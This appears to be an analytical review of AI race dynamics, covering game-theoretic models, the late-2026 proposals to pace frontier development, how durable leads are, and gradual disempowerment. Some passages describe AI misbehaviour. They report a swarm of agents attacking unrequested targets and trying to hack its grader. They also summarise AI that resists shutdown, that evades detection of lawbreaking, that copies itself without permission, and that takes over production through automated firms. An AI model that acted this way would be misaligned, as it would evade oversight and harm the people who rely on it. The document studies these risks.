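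Four "strategic worlds" are possible. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, they are in a stag hunt and could end up either both racing or both pausing. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races. The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part.

| Outcome | Cost of catastrophe if the states are level | Cost of catastrophe if one is 0.2 ahead |
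|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose one rival has a lead of 0.2 and both see a catastrophe as twice as bad as winning is good. The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause and a 38% chance if it alone races. With so little to lose, it accepts the risk of catastrophe. The leader would still rather pause than race too, since pausing gives it a 62% chance of winning safely and keeps the overall risk of catastrophe at about 6% instead of 15%. Convincing the leader that AI is dangerous is therefore not enough to stop the race. The laggard must fear a catastrophe more, or lose less by coming second. If a safe second place were worth half as much as winning, the laggard would pause too.

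Safe Harmony depends on Roussel and colleagues' assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. Under that assumption, a state may do best to pause even when its rival races, hoping to build a safe superintelligence first. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, one careless country endangers both, whoever wins. Roussel and colleagues' assumption makes sense if the first superintelligence could protect the world from later, more dangerous ones. They acknowledge that the loser might continue development, which would change the results.

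They also argue that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the network of government AI safety institutes that began to form in 2023. The trend is less clear than they suggest. In January 2025, President Trump revoked their main American example, an executive order on AI safety that President Biden had signed in October 2023. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium. This is a reason to treat their reading of the politics with care, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

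### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the paper on the "suicide region", argues that making a shared disaster worse does not deter rivals from racing. In its model, two states can each deploy AGI at a cost *I*, and the AGI is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the state that deployed it gets a prize *V* and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose *D*. The state that deploys first expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the one that follows expects −(1 − π)*D*. The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels out when a state compares the two options. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

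Suppose the AGI is safe with probability 0.7, the prize is 40, the disaster is 100 and deployment costs 10. The leader expects 28 − 30 − 10, a loss of 12, and the follower expects a loss of 30, so leading is better by 18. If the disaster is 1,000, the leader expects to lose 282 and the follower 300, so leading is still better by 18. A larger disaster only widens the range of prizes for which states race despite expecting a loss.

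This comparison leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Each would then keep what it has, worth 0, which is better than losing 12. If either state were sure its rival would wait, it would wait too, so the two states in the example are in a stag hunt. *Strategic Preemption* explicitly bases its result on a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. It describes the model by Abraham and colleagues as covering the choice before a race begins.

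The two models are closer than their conclusions suggest. The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model when the rival accelerates, which is why the cost made no difference there. Both models imply the same response to a rival that will not stop, but they differ on whether a state should assume it has such a rival.

*Strategic Preemption* itself allows for exceptions. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival was years away from deploying AGI, the leader could take time to weigh the danger properly. But monitoring might backfire near the end, because a laggard that saw its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. The paper therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. If the follower were sure of half, taking the lead would have downsides but bring no extra gain.

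### Pacing over time

In these models, rivals have few chances to respond to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by contrast, two firms can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Safety, meaning alignment research and institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. While either firm's capability is above the level of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Otherwise there is no risk. Racing means going at top speed. Pacing means, roughly, that the leader slows or stops so safety can keep up, while a firm that is behind may catch up.

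A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Which strategies are equilibria depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how likely a disaster is at any moment during a race:

- below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not;
- from there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
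- above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

As an invented example, suppose that at top speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 40% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 20%, and safety advances at half the top speed. The cutoffs are then hazards of about 10% and 20% a year.

Below 10%, both firms prefer a race and would turn down a binding agreement to slow down. Their profits grow by 20% a year when both race, against 10% when both pace, and the extra growth is worth more to them than the risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so a race that suits both firms can still be terrible for everyone else. Between 10% and 20%, both firms would rather both pace, but a firm whose rival always races should race too. Above 20%, racing is so dangerous that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even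 if its rival won't.

Faster safety research reduces the danger directly. It also makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth when they advance only as fast as safety does. If safety advanced at 80% of top speed in this example, the cutoffs would fall to about 4% and 8%.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice right away that a company has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. A firm that breaks an agreement can race for the whole lag before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built. With a hazard of 15% a year and a discount rate of 25%, pacing in the example can be sustained with any lag of up to about four years. With a hazard of 11%, close to the cutoff, the lag must be shorter than about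 eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag by letting outsiders track their internal progress.

### The proposals of late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the slowdown he called for in September. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then.

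His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies also signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

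*Strategic Preemption* predicts that a limited accident, or "warning shot", will not slow a race unless it changes the payoffs. The OpenAI incident is weak evidence against this prediction. It helped change Amodei's mind, but that does not mean anyone slowed down.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed defining the limits by a model's loss. Loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a language model predicts text during its first stage of training. Each company would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable.

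Amodei published another essay on the same day, calling for a "speed limit". Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei announced Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

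Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss was a poor basis for a limit because it reflects only the first stage of training. Models learn to write code and solve scientific problems largely in a later stage, reinforcement learning, so a company could keep to the limit and still build a much more capable model. Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game, and expected a limit on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

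By then the companies had agreed that limits were needed but on very little else, and no common limit was in force. Anthropic had chosen its delay and its waiting period itself, and it can reverse both without asking anyone. Six weeks is also short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger.

Some critics doubt the companies' motives. Landymore found it comical that Altman worries about the speed of a technology he is building. The writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the established companies and their profits. That suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among competitors to hold back new products resembles a cartel. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace only when it is more profitable. The profit comes from avoiding a disaster, but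 the model doesn't include customers, so it can't show whether pacing would benefit or harm them.

### Proving restraint

Companies can now offer some evidence that they are holding back. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organizations monitor such figures from inside the company.

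An early trial showed how hard it is for a company to prove its restraint to rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes what the evaluation group learned from unusually deep access to the company. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, but it means that the details that would prove a company's restraint might also help its rivals overtake it. Even with access, METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put the redacted evidence together, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

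Checking on a foreign government is even harder. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, as a case of rivals restraining themselves when facing a shared danger. But the convention has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program for years after joining. Proposals for AI often rely on monitoring the chips used in training. These are easier to find than a laboratory, but a government would still have to let others inspect them. Some writers would rather enforce restraint by threatening to sabotage a rival that races.

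Until China agrees to inspections, a slowdown limited to democracies has to fit within their lead. Slowing down for a year or two would use up America's average lead of seven months, unless chip restrictions extended that lead. A slower leader would also make racing more attractive to the laggard, as in the Subversion world.

### Rivals who disagree about the danger

Even perfect inspections cannot prevent a race if one country doesn't think there is much to fear. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list this as a limitation of their model. Suppose that, in their game, one country puts the shared cost at 25 and the other puts it at 10. The less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried one expects this, so it accelerates too, because it would get 35 by accelerating and only 19 by holding back.

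Amodei and Musk have publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is not zero. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes stable when the risk reaches 10%, so differences of this size could determine whether the companies have reason to hold back. Evidence that convinced everyone of the same risk would help more than a promise of restraint.

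Shared fear of AI can speed up the race if each side trusts itself more than its rival. A state that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, which *Strategic Preemption* calls a "saviour premium". The premium equals the difference the state sees in their chances of being safe, multiplied by the size of the disaster. The disaster therefore no longer cancels out when the state compares leading with following, and a greater fear of it makes the state race faster. In the earlier example, a state needed a prize of at least 14 to prefer leading. If it thought its own AGI had a 70% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%, it would prefer to lead for a prize of any size.

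## Does winning the race bring what racers expect?

Even if a country could gain a decisive advantage over every rival, the first to build AGI or superintelligence might not get that advantage, keep it or know how to use it. Anyone who models an AI race has to assign a value to winning, and advocates of racing assign a very high one because they expect the winner to gain this advantage.

In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written in 2025, Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis complained that advocates usually leave their premises unstated, and separated out four of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, drew up a similar list that includes another, about the rival's intentions. Combined, with the United States as the country that races, the premises are:

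1. AI can give a state a decisive advantage.
2. It would be good for the United States to get that advantage first.
3. The United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort.
4. A rival, usually China, is seeking it too or will do so whatever the United States does.
5. Racing is the best choice even after other countries react.

Besides Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, the best-known version of this case is a 2024 essay by Amodei. The essay called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", though Amodei now wants a slowdown.

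### How much power is enough?

Mateusz doubts that even a huge technological lead would give a state a decisive advantage. The United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against much weaker opponents. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have only stone-age technology, yet they have violently resisted outsiders' attempts at contact. If modern states can't impose their will there by morally acceptable means, AI would have to create an even wider technological gap for one superpower to impose its values on another.

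These examples show that people who resist are hard to govern, but not that they are hard to disarm. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then failed to control the country. India, which administers North Sentinel, leaves the islanders alone by choice. A government that feared a rival's AI would worry mainly about losing its own ability to retaliate. An AI that could disable that government's nuclear weapons would justify the fear, even if it gave the rival none of the lasting influence that advocates of racing hope for. A country therefore needs less power to frighten other governments than to achieve what racers want.

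### How long do leads last?

Even if a future AI could dominate a country using today's systems, it might not dominate one that is only a step behind. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration, a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a large lead, which may be hard to keep. Catching up can be easier than pushing ahead, partly because a rival can use distillation. A rival might also steal the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at two or three on a scale where five means protection against the best-resourced state hackers.

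The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models, which only their developers can run, roughly indicates how long a lead lasts. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, and the best ones are Chinese, so an ability stops being exclusive once these models have it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of this lag, and two government institutes give their own in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

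| Measured by | Ability | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

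The rows come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. Public tests may also understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?*, which pools 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, fit this pattern. It scored 75% to the 81% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public software engineering test, but 42% to 78% on a test that CAISI keeps private. The two tests have different tasks, however, so secrecy may only partly explain why the gap was larger on the private one.

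The lag also changes quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measured a peak of almost ten months in December 2024 and a lag of 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking was six to ten months in 2025 and had since narrowed. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and it warned that open models might not match these as fast. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

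All these estimates are under a year, but they compare released models, and a company may have a much stronger model that it hasn't released. A lag of a few months also matters more when progress is fast. If AI improved three times as quickly as before, a rival six months behind would lack progress that used to take a year and a half.

An intelligence explosion could therefore turn a short lead into a decisive one. Mateusz thought in 2025 that progress might stall, but this looks less likely after the acceleration Amodei described in September 2026. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue instead that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that it is most likely to lose control when AI improves very fast. This gives a country good reason not to count on winning, but it should not reassure anyone else.

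### What would the winner do next?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern assumes the winner has a lead of a year, or two at most, and asks, "Then what?" Every other country would now know that AGI was possible and would rush to build its own. The winner could hack their AI projects, seek a ban backed by air strikes, offer them a share of the technology to stop, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern challenges advocates of racing to say which of these a real government would do. Asking the AGI for a plan would not help if the government had already refused to carry out the only plans that would work.

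Gwern cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. The United States began its project to get the bomb before Hitler and continued after it was clear that Germany had no serious project. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Bombing Moscow first, as the mathematician John von Neumann favored, might have preserved American supremacy, but Gwern thinks it was never going to happen. Mateusz adds that the United States did not attack North Korea in the early 2000s either. Sabotage may be too slow. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, took several years to prepare, and China would be a harder target.

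Amodei's 2024 essay comes closest to an answer. It proposes a coalition that would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off joining. Mateusz objects that this works only if China can't catch up in the meantime. Building such a coalition would probably take years, so a seven-month lead would run out long before the coalition was complete.

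A short lead might still matter in war. The United States used the atomic bomb three weeks after first testing one, against a country that had none. In hacking, AISI thinks the lag gives defenders with access to the best models time to prepare. An attacker could use the same months to break into a rival's networks, and might keep that access after the rival caught up. But a country doesn't need the best AI to do damage. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

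### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it dangerous. They accept two of these assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. The first assumption requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It also requires an AI that could stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

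A rival that believed all this would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid that:

- The rival might not have realized what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
- The United States might keep the project secret, but the data centers would be very hard to hide.
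- The rival might expect to win. But then the race would be close, and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

If the rival can steal the research by spying, the United States gains little lead, but if the rival can't, it has more reason to attack.

A country that avoided war would still have to control the AI it had built. Losing control of an AI that could defeat any army would be catastrophic. Such an AI would have to be far ahead of every other AI, so it would probably have improved very quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. If the country kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup easier and undermine the hope that an American victory would protect democracy.

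Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, and that even imperfect inspections could make restraint possible. Their examples differ in how much trust this would take. With the payoffs in their table, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. In another example, the United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the superintelligence. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too. Counting the dangers of war and concentrated power would lower that threshold by an amount that depends on how large those dangers are.

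Someone who doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage escapes the trap but loses the main reason to race. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI improves gradually, its benefits will probably spread across borders, and countries can stay competitive without being first. A doubter can still want the United States to keep a general lead in technology, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. But some of the danger remains. Mateusz points out that an AI that couldn't give any country control of civilization might still be able to wreck it. Two countries racing for an advantage that neither could get might also end up in something like the Cold War, with AI making any war between them more destructive.

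Doubts about the other assumption are less reassuring. A badly informed government might never start racing, but it might also race for a prize that doesn't exist or attack a project that doesn't threaten it.

### Three objections to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is more dangerous than its advocates admit, that the winner may be unable to dominate the losers, and that there are better alternatives to racing.

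They list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as the deaths of 100 million people: a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, people misusing an AI they control, a preventive war, a gradual handover of power to machines, and many smaller disruptions that add up to a collapse. Making AI do what its developers intend would directly solve only the first. The other four also need laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time and public debate.

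Racing would also make technical safety research less useful. A test showing that a model is dangerous achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if racing doubled the pace of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaced it. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing AI down would slow their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that it would slow work on laws and institutions much less.

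They show the effect of their objections in a table of payoffs. It starts as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. The dangers reduce the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. Their doubt that the winner could dominate the losers reduces the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing is then no better than holding back if the rival holds back, but it is still better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races. A government that trusted these numbers would therefore still race if it had any doubt that its rival would hold back.

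Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend the numbers only as a rough ranking, and they note that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. Their case still depends heavily on the third objection, that a country can influence whether its rival races. They suggest doing this through agreements with inspections and penalties, joint work on safety, and perhaps threats of sabotage.

### Is it really an arms race?

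Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Such language encourages governments to see each other's progress as a threat, makes it harder to discuss safety openly, and could start a real race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested talking about AI as a shared opportunity instead.

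In 2021, the defense analyst Paul Scharre objected to calling AI competition an "arms race." The term refers to states increasing military spending unusually fast in response to each other, but AI then accounted for less than 1% of the US defense budget. Scharre also saw AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon. He still worried that armies would rush unsafe systems into use.

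Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. This growth makes the word "race" easier to defend. Scharre's objection to the word "arms" still has force, because the spending comes from companies investing to sell services, not from governments arming against each other.

The evidence that China is racing is thin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing in 2025, found no support in public statements or investment for the view that China was in a race to AGI. He also argued that the story of a race creates mistrust that makes cooperation harder. According to the journalist Garrison Lovely, cited by Mateusz, the commission that urged Congress to fund a new Manhattan Project gave no evidence that China wanted AGI for dominance. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on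 AI* (2026) describes Chinese officials as focused on spreading AI through the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress because of government policy and the constraints on their industry.

Chinese companies may be more ambitious than their government. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the heads of Chinese AI labs now talk openly about self-improving AI, and that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs's impression is that these companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In November, the Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. Four days later, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails",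 but China's account of their meeting gives little detail. None of this shows a government racing to superintelligence, but a company that built self-improving AI could draw its government into a race.

A government can also start a race by believing that one is already under way, as the United States did with its missiles in the late 1950s. Mateusz fears that a new Manhattan Project would provoke the Chinese effort it was meant to beat. This supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about language, but it also means that the lack of a race today is little reassurance that there won't be one next year. And a government with good evidence that a rival was racing could hardly ignore that evidence for fear of making matters worse.

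### A smaller prize

Doubts about the value of winning weaken the case for racing, but they also weaken the fear that rivals will race or attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge part of this in a footnote. If AI gives nobody a decisive advantage, losing is much less frightening, because the losers can resist the winner together and may eventually catch up. A rival that sees this has less reason to hurry or to bomb a data center.

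In the earlier example from the RAND model, halving the difference between winning and losing cuts the gain from accelerating alone from 16 to 8. That is less than the shared loss of 10, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

Two objections to racing partly conflict. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both countries race, partly because a state might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They then lower the payoff for racing alone because such an advantage is doubtful. But if it is doubtful, a war to prevent it is also less likely, so some of the first reduction should be reversed. The rest should stand, because an AI with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe whether or not any country could use AI to dominate the others.

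The risk of war depends on what governments believe about an AI lead. An American official who thinks leads fade quickly can't assume that Chinese officials agree, and China might attack to prevent an advantage that would never have come. A short lead is most dangerous when both sides think it is decisive. The side ahead would then feel pressure to use its advantage before it disappeared, and the side behind would expect this and have reason to act first.

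## Could competition push people out of control without a war?

People could lose control of the economy and the state even if nobody won the AI race, no AI system malfunctioned and no country attacked another. Suppose that companies, armies and ministries that hand decisions to AI do better than those that keep people in charge. The first group grows, and the second copies it or shrinks. Each handover makes sense to whoever approves it, but together they could leave people with little say over what the economy produces or what the government does. Developers who cut safety to win a race would make this worse, but the argument applies even to those who use carefully tested systems.

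### Natural selection among AI systems

The best-known version of this argument borrows from biology. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Natural selection acts on any population that meets them, whether of animals, ideas or computer programs.

- Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so Hendrycks expects many different systems and not a single dominant one.
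- Retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt old models to make new ones, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs, data and training methods.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. People copy the systems that are cheaper or more accurate and abandon the rest.

These conditions are easy to meet. Hendrycks thinks car designs and musical genres meet them too. Alarmingly, he expects selection to favor AIs with what he calls selfish traits, which help a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI can do everything the first can and a few profitable things besides, so it will tend to do better. Similarly, a system that is awkward to switch off will outlast one that is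 easy to switch off.

People would give up control in stages. At first they would check an AI's work carefully. After months without an error, they would save money by no longer checking. Then they would replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and let the AI spend money, direct other AIs, and hire and fire staff. A company that refused to take these steps would lose business to competitors that did.

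### How long would it take?

Suppose firms run by AI produce 1% of all output and grow by 10% a year, while other firms grow by 3%. The ratio of AI-run output to other output starts at 1/99 and rises each year by a factor of 1.10/1.03. AI-run firms produce half of all output when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.03) years, or about 70. The table shows how much this time depends on the growth rate.

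| Yearly growth of AI-run firms | Years to reach half of output | Years to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 239 | 353 |
| 10% | 70 | 103 |
| 50% | 12 | 18 |

Most of the change comes late. At 10% growth, AI-run firms have only about 9% of output after 35 years, halfway to the point where they have half. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, shows why. For two kinds of firm with fixed growth rates, it reduces to

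yearly change in share = *s*(1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*)/*w*,

where *s* is the share of AI-run firms, *a* and *b* are the yearly growth factors of the two kinds (1.10 and 1.03), and *w* is the average growth factor of the whole economy. AI-run firms gain 0.07 percentage points in the first year, but 1.6 points a year once they have half.

For these figures to hold, the gap in growth rates would have to last for decades. AI-run firms would need to keep finding customers, electricity and chips as they expanded. In the fastest case, they would have to grow about 140-fold in 12 years. Governments would have to leave them alone, and AI would have to keep its advantage over human managers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The example could also be too slow, because a human-run firm that switches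 to AI management adds all its output to the AI-run total at once.

Output is also a poor measure of control. The human-run firms in the 10% case grow to almost eight times their original size, and people might own the AI-run firms and collect the profits.

### Firms that run themselves

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how people might lose control of companies they still own. He imagines software that advises managers so well that they let it manage their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, in construction, materials and manufacturing, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people cheap and plentiful goods, so regulators who judge companies by their prices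 find nothing to object to. By the time people realize that the companies are working against their long-term interests, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate their managers first, and in another, their engineers. The ending is the same because competition rewards whoever automates the next step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever people, companies or machines carry out each part. If he is right, fixing one AI system or one company achieves little, because another will take its place. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each system safer.

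One reader of the post asked why a fully automated firm would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If its AI did what the owners wanted, the firm could compete as hard as any other and still pay its profits to people. In Critch's story, however, the firms' goals are opaque. Their developers trained them to be productive, and even their boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely keeping them content. The story therefore depends on owners being unable to check what their firms are trying to do. Even if owners can check, many people own few or no shares and would receive little or nothing in dividends.

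### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain why those people might lose out. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People have influence through voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also because they are needed. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator's police can refuse an order.

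AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' taxes and labor. A government that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive large revenues that don't depend on citizens' work. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its citizens to work.

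Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live well, perhaps better than now, but have less and less influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. People in the first situation could fail to notice that the second is approaching. In the paper's simple model, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every job, so workers might get no early warning from their pay.

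Culture could change in the same way. Ideas that destroyed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, an ideology could do people much more harm and still survive.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to protect people from another moves the problem to the protecting institution. If the government taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing disempowerment, but they suggest tracking it, for instance by measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Anthropic already publishes a related figure for its own AI research.

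### Wolves or dogs?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) challenge the biological argument. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce and usually exclude those that bite people, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. AI developers likewise decide which models to build, release and withdraw, so GPT-4 did not have to fight other models for survival to produce GPT-5.

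Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of natural selection. His three conditions cover selection of any kind, but his prediction of selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army might want a lethal machine. AI systems could also "go feral" by copying themselves without human permission, and the two agree that competition could then make those systems selfish. Boudry still takes the evolutionary danger seriously in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), where he calls selection a proven way of producing selfish, aggressive creatures. He thinks the more common argument that AI would try to preserve itself, which Omohundro made in 2008, rests on shakier assumptions.

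Hendrycks had answered the point about breeding in an appendix a year before Boudry and Friederich published their paper. People choose which AI systems to develop, but he wrote that most of their choices are "a function of competition, not a function of what improves safety the ...". A developer that bred out every selfish trait might lose its customers to one that didn't. Once a system runs a bank or a power grid, its owner can't easily replace it.

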